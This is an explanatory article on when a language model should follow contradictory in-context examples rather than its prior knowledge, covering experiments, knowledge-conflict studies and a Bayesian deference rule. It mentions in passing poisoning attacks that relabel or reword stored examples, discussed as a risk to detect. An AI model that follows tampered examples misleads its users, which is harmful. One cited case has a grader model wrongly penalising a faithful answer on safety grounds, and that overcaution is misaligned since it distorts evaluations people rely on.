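# When in-context examples should override what a language model already knows

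## In-context examples and what a model already knows

In-context learning means that a language model changes its answers because of examples or other text in its prompt, with no change to its weights. A user who wants emails sorted into folders can paste in ten sorted emails and one unsorted one, and the model will usually sort the last one by the same pattern. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) gives an example from programming, in which a model writing a new file for a software project can match the style of the files already in its prompt. In cases like these, the examples narrow down what the user wants without contradicting what the model learned in training. Sometimes the examples do contradict it, and someone has to decide whether the model should follow the examples or its training.

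Suppose a prompt contains eight labelled film reviews. The four favourable reviews, such as "Funny, warm and beautifully shot", are all labelled "negative", and the four unfavourable ones, such as "Two hours I will never get back", are all labelled "positive". The prompt ends with a ninth review, "I would happily see it again", for the model to label.

From its training alone, the model would answer "positive", but the pattern in the examples points to "negative". The right answer depends on which process produced the examples, and at least three different processes would produce exactly this text.

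The user may have redefined the labels. A team that screens reviews for complaints could use "negative" as a medical laboratory does, to mean that it found nothing, and then "negative" is the correct label for a happy customer. Or the user may have accidentally swapped two spreadsheet columns while copying the data, and still wants happy customers labeled "positive". Or an outsider with access to the stored examples may have reversed the labels so that the system misfiles later reviews. In that case the user also wants "positive", and would want to hear about the tampering. The text is identical in all three cases. One can argue about which explanation is most likely. Eight reversals in a row look more systematic than careless, but a careless column swap would also reverse every label.

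The unfavourable reviews are important because eight favourable reviews labelled "negative" would fit both a reversed rule and a rule that the answer is always "negative", so the prompt couldn't show which one a model had picked up. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested one-sided prompts on six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to tell descriptions of dogs from descriptions of cats, and all eight examples had the same label, the opposite of the right answer. Accuracy fell to 12% or less, compared with 51% to 86% when the two labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 42% when seven of the eight labels were misleading and zero when all eight were. Liu's explanation is that models treat the labels in the examples as the complete list of allowed answers.

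### The terms

Each review together with its label is a demonstration, or example. The model's zero-shot answer is its reply when the prompt contains the request and the ninth review but not the eight examples. Researchers use this answer to measure prior knowledge, meaning what the model would answer from its training without the examples.

Zero-shot accuracy, measured without any examples in the prompt, is a rough measure of what a model already knows. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, judge whether two questions asked the same thing. Its zero-shot accuracy was 40.6%, worse than random guessing, but rose to 78.4% with eight correct examples. Eight examples can hardly have taught the model what a paraphrase is, so it more likely had the knowledge already but failed to apply it without examples.

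Experimenters probe the conflict by changing the labels and leaving the reviews alone:

| Kind of label | After a favourable review | After an unfavourable review |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "positive" | "negative" |
| Flipped | "negative" | "positive" |
| Arbitrary | "foo" | "bar" |
| Random | either word, by chance | either word, by chance |

With flipped labels, the examples contradict the model's prior knowledge. With arbitrary labels, prior knowledge of the labels doesn't help. Nothing in training connects a good review with "foo", so the model has to work out the pairing from the examples. Random labels are assigned without regard to the input, so the examples contain no pairing to work out.

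The following rate is the share of test items on which the model gives the answer the examples imply. In Krishna Kumar's experiment on a standard set of film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy against the ordinary labels was 90.4% with no examples, 92.5% with eight correct ones and 47.4% with eight flipped ones. With only two labels, every answer that misses the ordinary label matches the flipped one, so the following rate with flipped examples was 52.6%. Krishna Kumar puts more weight on a "semantic override rate" of zero, and concludes from it that small models cannot flip their labels. But that rate counts only answers that match both the ordinary label and the flipped label, which no answer can do, so it would be zero for any model.

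The same prompts also opened with an instruction to classify the sentiment of the review, so the flipped examples contradicted both the user's instruction and the model's training. A mistake in the data is therefore a somewhat more plausible explanation here than for the bare film prompt.

Instruction tuning trains a language model further on tasks phrased as instructions, such as "Is this review positive or negative?", paired with correct answers. These answers use "positive" in its ordinary sense. Wei and colleagues (2023) found in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* that instruction tuning makes models less likely to follow in-context examples with flipped labels, such as positive reviews labeled "negative".

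### Recognising a task and learning a new one

Examples can do two separate jobs. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) call it task recognition when the examples show the model which familiar task the user has in mind, and task learning when the examples teach it a new mapping from inputs to answers.

A stack of film reviews with the words "positive" and "negative" beside them is enough for recognition. The task is sentiment analysis, and the model can already do sentiment analysis. It makes no difference which label sits beside which review, a condition that Pan and colleagues write as an equation:

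P(y | x, (x₁, y₁), …, (x_K, y_K)) = P(y | x, {x₁, …, x_K}, {y₁, …, y_K})

Here x is the new review, y its label and K the number of examples. On the left the model has the examples as pairs, while on the right it has the same reviews and labels without knowing which label belongs to which review. Reversing every label in the film prompt still leaves four "positive" and four "negative", so a model that only recognises tasks answers "positive", as it would after correct examples, whereas a model that learns from the pairs answers "negative". With correct labels both processes lead to the same answer, and an ordinary accuracy test cannot distinguish them, so researchers began changing the labels.

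An early experiment seemed to show that in-context examples work almost entirely through recognition. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each with two methods of prediction (hence the "12 models" in the abstract), on as many as 26 datasets, normally with sixteen examples in the prompt. When they replaced the labels in the examples with random ones, performance fell by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

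Other changes to the examples lowered performance more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points for models that predicted the label directly from the input. On this evidence, the examples helped mainly by showing the kind of text to expect, the possible labels and the layout. Min and colleagues concluded that, if learning means capturing the correspondence between inputs and labels, language models "do not learn new tasks at test time". They allowed that the models do learn under a looser definition that includes adapting to the format and the label list.

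These averages don't show that models ignore labels, because they hide some large effects. Min and colleagues reported a loss of nearly 14 points for one model on a dataset of financial news, and they acknowledged later work in which negated labels substantially lowered performance. Kossen, Rainforth and Gal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, reran the comparison with more sensitive measures and found that random labels almost always hurt performance when the model could do the task at all. Random labels also don't test whether a model can follow a rule that conflicts with what it already knows. With two labels to choose from, a random label is right half the time, and the wrong ones follow no rule. A model that could follow a rival rule might still fall back on prior knowledge here, because the prompt, unlike the film prompt, contains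 no rival rule.

Pan and colleagues resolved much of the dispute by comparing models of different sizes. They tested the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families on 16 classification datasets with correct, random and arbitrary labels. With random labels, where only recognition can help, accuracy stayed roughly flat as model size and the number of examples increased. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat chance by about 10 points with eight examples. With arbitrary labels such as digits, small models did poorly, while large ones improved steeply with size and with more examples. OPT-66B and the largest GPT-3 model needed only sixteen examples to do as well with arbitrary labels as with correct ones. Most of the earlier experiments by Min and colleagues used models of 13 billion parameters or fewer, so they mainly covered sizes at which recognition dominates.

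Pan and colleagues caution that a model that can use digits as labels may be translating them back into concepts it already has, which would be an elaborate form of task recognition. Later papers still distinguish task recognition from task learning. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces the two processes to different attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the prompt to another. Removing the recognition heads made task recognition collapse, while removing the learning heads mainly lowered accuracy. *AudioICL-Bench* (2026) applies the distinction to models that take sound as input, and argues that their reported successes come largely from recognizing familiar tasks such as transcribing speech.

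### One behaviour, opposite scores

Models can follow reversed labels at least some of the time. Researchers have given contradictory answers about whether they should, mostly by choosing which outputs to mark as correct without arguing for the choice.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu et al., 2026) includes a prompt very close to the film prompt in a set of tests meant to separate shallow pattern-matching from generalisation. The examples label a great movie "Negative" and a terrible film "Positive", and the test item is a review about a smile on your face. The scoring records "Intelligence" if the model answers "Negative", which is taken to show that it has inferred the task, and "Parrot" if it answers "Positive", which is attributed to a memorised association. Wen and colleagues tracked models through training and found that they often switched abruptly between the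 two answers, so by this scoring a model gains and loses intelligence as it trains. Wei and colleagues take a similar view, calling the overriding of prior knowledge an "emergent ability" of large models.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, start from the same finding and describe it as a weakness. They argue that larger models are more sensitive to noise in the prompt and may be worse at in-context learning than small ones. They support this with a mathematical analysis of simplified models, in which a small model keeps only the most important features of its input, while a large one covers more features and so lets in more noise. The analysis helps explain why size matters, but it can't show whether following the examples is a fault, because it assumes from the start that labels departing from the true answer are noise.

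Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) treat this behaviour as a hazard in *Overthinking the Truth*. They swapped labels according to a fixed rule, which in a two-label task gives the film prompt again, and they call the result "harmful context-following". With forty examples, the model GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower after swapped labels than after correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J came to choose the wrong label dictated by the rule about twice as often as it had at the start. Wen and colleagues would have counted that as success, whereas Halawi and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible in order to remove them. Their motivating case is an inexperienced programmer who gives a model insecure code and gets insecure code back, because the model reproduces the user's errors along with the user's intentions. Security researchers go further and treat altered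 examples as an attack, as He, Xu and colleagues (2024) do with reworded text in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, and Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) do with relabelled rows of data in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*.

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, treat following the examples as a failure in one experiment and a success in another. In the first, they give models of around a billion parameters examples in which every label is wrong, mark the answers against the ordinary labels, and explain the poor results by saying that more examples "mislead the model". In the second, they flip the labels consistently in both the examples and the answer key, and report that all the models can learn the new task. When a task has only two labels, making every label wrong is the same as flipping them, so the prompts are identical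 and only the answer key differs.

These researchers mostly agree about what models do. Each answer key fits one way the film prompt could have come about: "negative" is right if the user redefined the labels, but wrong if the user mixed up two columns or somebody corrupted the data. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* remarks in passing that an ideal model given false information "would rely on memorized facts", which sounds like the opposite of Wen and colleagues' ideal. But a label is false only if the user meant it in the ordinary sense, and the prompt doesn't show whether the user did.

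Theoretical work tends to make assumptions that exclude this difficulty. One prominent account, which *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) summarises, treats examples as evidence about which task generated the prompt, so predictions improve as it becomes clearer which task that was. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a formal assumption that the examples and the new input share a single task, the one the user intends. Under that assumption, the film prompt is easy, since the examples show the reversed task and the answer is "negative". The assumption fails when columns have been swapped or the examples have been tampered with, because the examples then show a different task from the one the user wants.

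Judging whether "negative" is right or wrong requires more information than the examples provide. It would help to know whether the user had announced a new meaning for the labels, who supplied the examples, and whether anyone else could have altered them. It would also help to know how the answer will be used, since a program written for the reversed coding and a manager who reads "negative" as bad news need different outputs. Another useful fact would be how often examples that contradict the model's training turn out to be right in the setting where it is used.

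## Working out what the examples are meant to do

A deference policy is a rule for when a model follows the examples in its prompt, relies on its prior knowledge, asks for clarification or abstains. Before the model can weigh the examples against its training, it has to work out what would make an answer correct. If the examples define a convention, the user decides what is correct. If they assert facts, the answer has to match the facts about the world. If they direct attention to evidence in the input, such as a photograph, the answer has to match that evidence.

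Each prompt in this table contradicts what a model would probably answer from training:

| What the examples do | Examples in the prompt | New item | Answer from training | Answer the examples imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define a convention | "The whole site is down": priority 5. "Please update our logo": priority 1 | "Customers can't pay" | 1 | 5 |
| Assert facts | Capital of Turkey: Istanbul. Capital of Brazil: São Paulo. Capital of Morocco: Casablanca | Capital of Canada | Ottawa | Toronto |
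| Direct attention to the input | Photo of a five-legged dog: 5 legs. Photo of a two-legged parrot: 2 legs | Photo of a three-legged peacock | 2 | 3 |

Many organisations use priority 1 for their most urgent work, but this support team uses 5, and that choice is the team's to make. A model that follows the examples puts the payment failure at the top of the queue, while one that ignores them puts it at the bottom with the logo ticket. Following the examples does harm only if the team mixed up its own numbers, and the team can fix that by correcting the examples, which wouldn't work if the model ignored them.

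Toronto is not the capital of Canada, whatever the user's examples suggest. If the user wants capitals, a model that follows the examples puts a false entry in the table, where later readers have no reason to doubt it, while ignoring the examples does little harm. But all three examples name the country's largest city, so the user may have put the wrong heading on a column of largest cities, in which case "Ottawa" is the wrong entry. The model can limit the harm from either mistake by answering "Ottawa" and mentioning the pattern. The user might also want wrong answers, say for a quiz about common mistakes. The examples would then define a convention about what to write, even though they are about geography.

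The photos of the dog and the parrot show that the user wants a count of the visible legs. They don't show how many legs the peacock has, but the model can count those in the picture. Following the examples reduces accuracy only if the model counts badly. If the model ignores them, it gives the typical number for each species, which is wrong whenever the picture shows an unusual number.

Some prompts could be of more than one kind. With the reversed film labels, the user may have redefined "negative", in which case the labels define a convention, or swapped two columns, in which case the labels are factually wrong about the reviews.

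Examples can also unintentionally change how a model interprets a question. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new language model, describes a Russian question meant to ask how long crows incubate their eggs. With no examples, the model gave the number of eggs. With one example, about the year of Pushkin's birth, it gave the breeding season. With two short examples, it gave the incubation time, as intended, but the developers still call this sensitivity undesirable. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) describes a related problem, in which correctly labelled examples lower accuracy because their inputs look different from the new input and change how the model interprets the task.

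### One contradiction, several tasks

Whether a model should follow a passage that contradicts its memory depends on what the user asked it to do with the passage. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested this by keeping the contradiction fixed and changing the task. For each model, the study collected questions on which the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected a rival. It paired each question with passages that supported the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. One question was about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model attributed them to a boulder thrown out by an asteroid impact, a plausible contradicting passage would attribute them to the gravity of Mars, and an implausible one to a dance party.

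The plausible passages came from existing collections of questions with more than one defensible answer. GPT-4o wrote the implausible ones. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model:

| Task | Correct answer | Agreeing passage | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the relevant sentence | The passage's sentence | 75.1 | 71.4 | 80.4 |
| Use only the passage | The passage's answer | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 |
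| Use only memory | The model's earlier answer | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.5 |
| Combine memory and passage | Both answers, if they differ | 84.4 | 61.5 | 69.0 |
| Compare two passages | Both answers, if they differ | 82.3 | 60.2 | 67.1 |

The scores for using only the passage or only memory are percentages of exact matches. The other scores give partial credit, so they overstate how well the model did. When the model had to combine what it remembered with a passage that plausibly contradicted it, it gave exactly the right pair of answers only 0.5% of the time.

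Passages that contradicted what the model knew did little harm when it only had to copy a sentence, but a lot on other tasks. Models tended to answer from memory when told to use only the passage, and to follow the passage, especially a plausible one, when told to use only memory. GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the experiment, scored 89.2% on memory-only questions with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. On passage-only questions, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible contradictions than with agreeing passages.

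Making a model generally more or less deferential therefore can't solve both problems. Sun and colleagues extended the plausible passages with an explanation arguing for the rival answer. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's passage-only score from 47.2% to 57.4% and cut its memory-only score from 48.5% to 28.1%.

The fall from 89.2% to 33.7% shows that GPT-5.2 often failed to ignore a passage when told to, but not that it came to believe falsehoods that often. The memory task counts an answer as correct if it matches what the model believed beforehand, and real sources support many of the plausible alternatives. The agreeing passage also contains the expected answer, so the model may have copied some of the correct answers behind its 89.2% score from the passage.

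Models that grade other models' answers can misjudge the task in the same way. In one case, a passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil for toothache, and a model accurately repeated this advice. GPT-4o, the grader, marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous, although it was supposed to compare the answer with a reference based on the passage.

Newer models respond strongly when the prompt names the source they should trust. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) suggests that some experiments found models keeping to what they already knew, while others found them following the prompt, because the experiments had put models in three different situations. In the paper's first test, the model saw a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film, and then a question about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the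 time. In the second test, the model answered the question before it saw the sentence, and the rate fell to 85.1%, with 95% for obscure subjects and 72% for well-known ones.

The third test changed the instruction. When the prompt said to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence every time. When it said to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, they differed widely:

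| Model | Followed the false sentence when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.8% |

GPT-5.5 looks far better here than GPT-5.2 did in the memory-only task, but the experiments differ in more than the model. Jeripity Venkata used single sentences with randomly chosen wrong names and told the model to expect errors, whereas the plausible passages in *Task Matters* were realistic prose with a defensible answer. A developer can reasonably expect a clear instruction to help, but not to keep the error rate as low as 6% on real documents.

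### When the answer is in the picture

The case for overriding prior knowledge is strongest when examples direct a model to evidence it can inspect. The three-legged peacock comes from *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), a study by Wang, Wu and colleagues at Princeton University. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, often say that this peacock has two legs. The researchers wanted to know whether the models can't count the legs or can count them but answer from what they know about peacocks.

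The researchers built a test set of 650 ordinary images and 510 edited ones. Each question was about the number of an animal's legs, an animal's colour, the shape of a traffic sign, the direction an object faces, or the position of one object relative to another. Each edit changed only the property being asked about, for instance by turning an octagonal stop sign into a diamond. An image generator had also produced or redrawn the ordinary images, so traces of the generator couldn't reveal which images had been edited. Two people labelled every image without knowing the intended answer, and the researchers kept an image only if both chose that answer and found the image clear.

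Each possible answer appeared about equally often in the prompt's examples. Otherwise, a model might have improved just by learning that "3" was a common answer. The examples also mixed ordinary and edited images, so the rule "report what is visible" fits them all, while a rule such as "say something unexpected" would fail on the ordinary ones.

With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 235B, the largest model in the study, gained 27.2 percentage points in accuracy on edited images and 2.9 on ordinary ones. A 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on edited images and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. If the examples had mainly taught the answer format, accuracy should have risen about equally on both kinds of image.

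For the large model, the gains on edited images ranged from 12.3 points for relative position to 39.8 for direction. The direction result is harder to interpret because all the edited objects faced up or down and none of the ordinary ones did. The examples may have helped by showing that "up" and "down" were possible answers. The other four tasks have less of this problem, and in all four the gains were larger on edited images than on ordinary ones.

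Other checks suggest that the content of the examples mattered. Sixteen examples raised the 32-billion-parameter model's counting accuracy from 32.1% to 54.4%, but accuracy was only 28.4% when blank pictures replaced the example images. On simple shapes, the researchers shuffled the answers so that they no longer matched the example pictures. With 32 such examples, the largest model's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 57.5%, while a 2-billion-parameter model's barely changed. The large model used the pairing of pictures and answers, so bad examples could also hurt it more.

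Overriding the prior was right in this study because the question was about the picture. What peacocks usually look like is poor evidence about one in plain view, though it would be good evidence about an unseen one. The model also didn't have to trust any claims by the user, since the examples indicated a method for finding the answer in the image.

In the counting task, however, the examples raised the largest model's score by 29.4 points on edited images but lowered it by 6.3 on ordinary ones. The examples led the model to count legs instead of recalling that dogs have four. Recall gives the right answer for nearly every real dog, while counting legs in a photograph is error-prone. Wang and colleagues also found counting unreliable with 8 to 16 plain shapes, where no prior knowledge interfered and examples still didn't reliably improve the count.

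Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how many of the images are unusual. If a share *p* of them is unusual and all errors matter equally, the examples improve counting overall when 29.4*p* > 6.3(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 18%. Unusual images would be far rarer than that in a pet-photo app but far more common in a vet's records of amputations, where they also matter most.

### How the wording of a claim changes the response

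Users often contradict a model in a passing remark or question, and the phrasing affects whether the model agrees. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, took 3,462 facts, replaced each with a falsehood such as "London is the capital of France", and expressed every falsehood in 19 ways. They asked each model two yes-or-no questions, one about the true answer and one about the false one, and counted it as persuaded only if it rejected the truth and accepted the falsehood. The main analysis covers 16 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters and includes only facts that each model had got right beforehand.

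Models followed the context more often when it used commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), formal language, appeals to authority, suppositions, emotional appeals or the tone people use with small children. They followed it less often when it used tentative claims, questions, reports of someone else's belief or counterfactuals such as "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France." The comparison uses average ranks across models, so it shows which wordings tend to be more persuasive but not by how much.

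Some of this is sensible. "My brother believes" and "might be" signal weak evidence, so a model should discount the claims they introduce. A reference work deserves more weight than a brother's belief, if the reference is genuine. But neither "Okay sweetie" nor an order to remember something is evidence about France.

A user who writes "Suppose London is the capital of France" is setting up a premise, and a model that answers the next question within that premise may have understood the user correctly. Du and colleagues count this answer as following the context, just as they do when a model accepts a false statement. Their rate measures how often models go along with a claim, so someone still has to judge which of those cases are mistakes.

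Larger Gemma and Llama models generally followed the claims less often than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models usually followed them less often than their untuned versions. But the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-8B followed them 18.1 points more often than the untuned one, so a developer can't assume that tuning has made a particular model more resistant.

### Cues to what the user wants

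The best cue is an explicit instruction, such as "We use 5 for our most urgent tickets", which settles what the examples alone leave open. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) measured how well Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct follows such instructions. They told the model to read one word as another, for example "letter" as "mouse", and gave it a sentence to complete, such as "The cat chased the tiny gray…". Across 870 pairs of words, the average probability of the redefined word rose from 0% to 59%.

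But a single ordinary sentence about a mouse, placed after the instruction, was enough to make the model prefer "mouse" again. A user who redefines "negative" and later uses it in the usual sense could undo the redefinition without noticing. It is safer to state the convention together with examples that follow it, and to avoid using the old meaning elsewhere in the prompt. Small models may need more help, since *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) gives cases in which they performed a familiar task despite an instruction to depart from it.

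The source of the examples matters because only some people can set a convention. Labels the user typed carry the user's authority, but labels on a web page the model retrieved don't. Examples in a shared store are only as trustworthy as the people who can edit it. The application should record where each example came from, because the source can't be verified from the text alone. Anyone can write "According to the World Factbook", and such wording is among the more persuasive kinds.

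Consistency among the examples helps to tell a rule from careless mistakes. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) distinguishes examples that contradict what a model knows from examples that contradict each other. If three of eight similar tickets use the scale one way and five use it the other way, the team has probably made mistakes. If all eight agree, a convention is more likely, though not certain. It also helps to ask whether the pattern has a sensible purpose. Random errors would rarely produce the largest city three times in a row.

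The model should also consider whether the user has the authority to decide the matter. Users can decide what a label means, how to number priorities and which spelling to use, but not what dose of a drug is safe. They also aren't entitled to request some kinds of conduct, however many examples demonstrate them.

Models often fail to correct a false claim when it is part of a routine task. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, presented 300 false claims to eight models, first alone and then as material for a task. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims when they stood alone and 10.0% when they were part of a task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 99.0% and 68.3%. The task prompts also discouraged unrequested commentary, so the models left some claims uncorrected because they were following instructions. But such an instruction is a convention about format and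 doesn't make the claim true. A model can follow it and still add one line about the error, or leave the false claim out.

### When to ask

A model should ask when two plausible readings lead to different answers and a wrong guess would do more harm than the interruption. If the film prompt contains one review to label, the model can answer "negative" and mention that it followed the reversed labels. If there are ten thousand reviews to label, a wrong guess would affect the whole batch, so the model should first ask something like, "Your examples label favourable reviews 'negative'. Is that intended?"

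The model seldom needs to ask about a factual conflict. It can give the true answer and point out the discrepancy, as with Ottawa. With a picture of a peacock, it can look again and report that three legs are visible and that peacocks normally have two. If nobody is available to answer questions, as in an overnight job, the program can set the doubtful items aside, or continue on a stated assumption if the results are easy to reverse.

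Models don't reliably do this by themselves. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. Most of the models recognised the majority of the ambiguous questions, often 60% to 80%, when asked directly whether a question was ambiguous. But when they were simply asked to answer, even the models that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions, and less often when the prompt included retrieved passages. The models were from the GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generation or earlier, so current ones may ask for clarification more often.

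Instructing these models to ask whenever a question seems ambiguous would make them ask too often, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. The decision to ask has to account for how likely each reading is, which requires an estimate of how often examples like these are right.

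## A rule for weighing examples against prior knowledge

Whether a model should follow the examples, ask, or keep to its own answer depends on how likely each explanation of the examples is. Bayes' theorem combines how common an explanation is in general with how well it predicts what is in the prompt. For two rival explanations A and B:

P(A | examples) / P(B | examples) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(examples | A) / P(examples | B)]

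The first bracket is the prior odds, or how many times more common A is than B before anyone reads the prompt. The second is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable these examples are under A than under B. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each independent piece of evidence raises or lowers the log-odds by a fixed amount.

### Counting flipped labels

In the film prompt, favourable reviews carry the label "negative". Suppose, for illustration, that one user in a thousand deliberately reverses the labels, and that users mislabel 5% of reviews whichever meaning they intend. A favourable review then has a 95% chance of being labelled "negative" if the user reversed the labels and a 5% chance if not. Each flipped example therefore multiplies the odds that the user reversed the labels by 95/5, or 19.

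The odds of relabelling start at 1 to 999, and each flipped example multiplies them by 19. One flipped example raises the probability of relabelling to about 2%, two raise it to 27%, three to 87% and four to 99%. A model that reasoned this way would barely react to the first flipped label and would be nearly certain of relabelling by the fourth. Researchers have fitted similar curves to real models. Each ordinary example divides the odds by 19, so five flipped and three ordinary examples leave the probability at 27%, the same as two flipped examples alone.

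The number of examples needed depends more on the error rate than on the prior. If one user in fifty reverses the labels, instead of one in a thousand, the model needs one fewer example to reach the same confidence. But if people mislabel 20% of reviews instead of 5%, each flipped label multiplies the odds by only 4, and the model needs six flipped labels to reach 80% confidence that the user has reversed them.

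Multiplying by 19 each time also assumes that labeling mistakes are independent. A column swap flips every label at once, so the calculation must include it as a separate explanation with its own prior.

### Explanations that predict the same labels

Sabotage raises the same difficulty as a column swap. Suppose that in one prompt in two thousand an outsider has reversed the labels, with the same 5% rate of slips. Relabelling then starts out twice as likely as sabotage. Both explanations predict each flipped label equally well, so the odds between them stay at 2 to 1 after three examples, eight or a thousand:

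| Flipped examples | Relabelling, if error is the only alternative | Relabelling, if sabotage is also possible | Ordinary label is right, if sabotage is also possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 98% |
| 2 | 27% | 23% | 77% |
| 3 | 87% | 61% | 39% |
| 4 | 99% | 66% | 34% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 67% | 33% |

By the fourth example, the flipped labels are almost certainly not careless errors, and further examples add almost no information. The probability that the user wants the reversed label levels off at two thirds.

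The physicist E. T. Jaynes made this argument about telepathy in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook *Probability Theory*. In a published experiment, Gloria Stewart had reportedly guessed 9,410 of 37,100 cards correctly, when luck would give about 7,420. If luck and telepathy were the only possible explanations, telepathy would be practically certain. But careless records, a hidden mirror or selective reporting could have produced the same score, and Jaynes thought each of these was more likely than telepathy before seeing the score. A higher score would only have strengthened his belief in deception.

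To put the probability of relabelling above two thirds, the model needs evidence that is more likely under relabelling than under sabotage. This could be information about who can edit the examples, or a statement of the convention in a message that an outsider couldn't have written. If access controls make sabotage ten times rarer, the odds become 20 to 1 and the maximum probability rises to 95%. The pattern of flipped labels can also be evidence, because an attacker who wants to hide complaints about one film has no reason to flip the labels for every other film.

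### How sure the model has to be

Whether 67% is enough depends on the cost of a mistake. Let a right answer score +1, a wrong one −L and abstaining 0. An answer that is right with probability *q* then scores on average

*q* − L(1 − *q*) = (1 + L)*q* − L

This is positive only when *q* is above L/(1 + L). If a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good (L = 1), the threshold is 50%. It is 80% for L = 4 and 95% for L = 19.

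With L = 1, the model in the table still gives the ordinary label after two flipped examples and follows the reversal after three. With L = 4, it gives the ordinary label after one flipped example, but from the second example on, neither answer reaches 80%, so it should abstain. More examples can't change that, because they can justify following the reversal only if L is below 2.

Asking the user is often better than abstaining, because the reply can lead to a right answer. If the reply settles the matter and the interruption subtracts *c* from the score, asking scores 1 − *c*. Answering at once is then better only when the chance of being wrong is below *c*/(1 + L). With one review to label, *c* = 0.5 and L = 1, the model should ask if its chance of error is above 25%. With ten thousand reviews, the interruption subtracts very little per label, so almost any doubt justifies asking.

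*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating the threshold in the question itself. The prompt would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. That penalty is the same rule solved for L. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) Nine of the ten well-known benchmarks it reviewed graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". That amounts to L = 0, so guessing is the best policy however unsure the model is.

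They leave out errors that come from misunderstanding what the user meant, such as answering about mobile phones when the question was about landlines. But the film prompt poses this problem, so a confidence threshold helps only if the model's stated confidence accounts for uncertainty about what the user meant.

Models can learn to respond to a stated threshold, though imperfectly. He, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that an earlier attempt failed because the training procedure rescaled the rewards, which mostly erased the difference between a large penalty and a small one. They removed the rescaling and trained a model of 4 billion parameters. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model declined more questions, from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90%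 target on average. On obscure factual questions, of which it could answer only about 5% correctly, its accuracy fell short of the requested level by an average of 38 points.

### Why no fixed policy suits every deployment

In a real deployment, context reliability (π), the share of cases in which the answer implied by the context is right, replaces the invented priors. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) studies how policies that ignore π perform in retrieval, where a program fetches documents or database facts for the model to answer from. The paper sets L = 1, so a model should commit to its most probable answer if that answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

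One crude policy is to always follow the context. It is right in a share π of cases and wrong in the rest, so it scores π − (1 − π) = 2π − 1. Another is to always answer from memory, which scores 2*m* − 1, where *m* is the model's accuracy from memory. Following the context is therefore better only when π is greater than *m*. If *m* is 0.7, memory scores 0.4, while following the context scores 0.8 at π = 0.9 and −0.4 at π = 0.3. Always abstaining scores 0, which is the best of the three when both π and *m* are below one half.

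On a graph with π on the horizontal axis, following the context is a rising straight line and answering from memory is a flat one. Someone who knows π can choose whichever line is higher. The upper edge of the two lines is flat until π = *m* and then rises, so it is convex, meaning that a straight line joining any two points on the edge never falls below the edge.

Pham and Tran's general proof uses the same picture. Sort the questions into those with right contexts and those with wrong ones, and assume that deployments differ only in the mixture. A policy that takes no account of π has an average score on right contexts, S(1), and another on wrong contexts, S(0). Its overall score is

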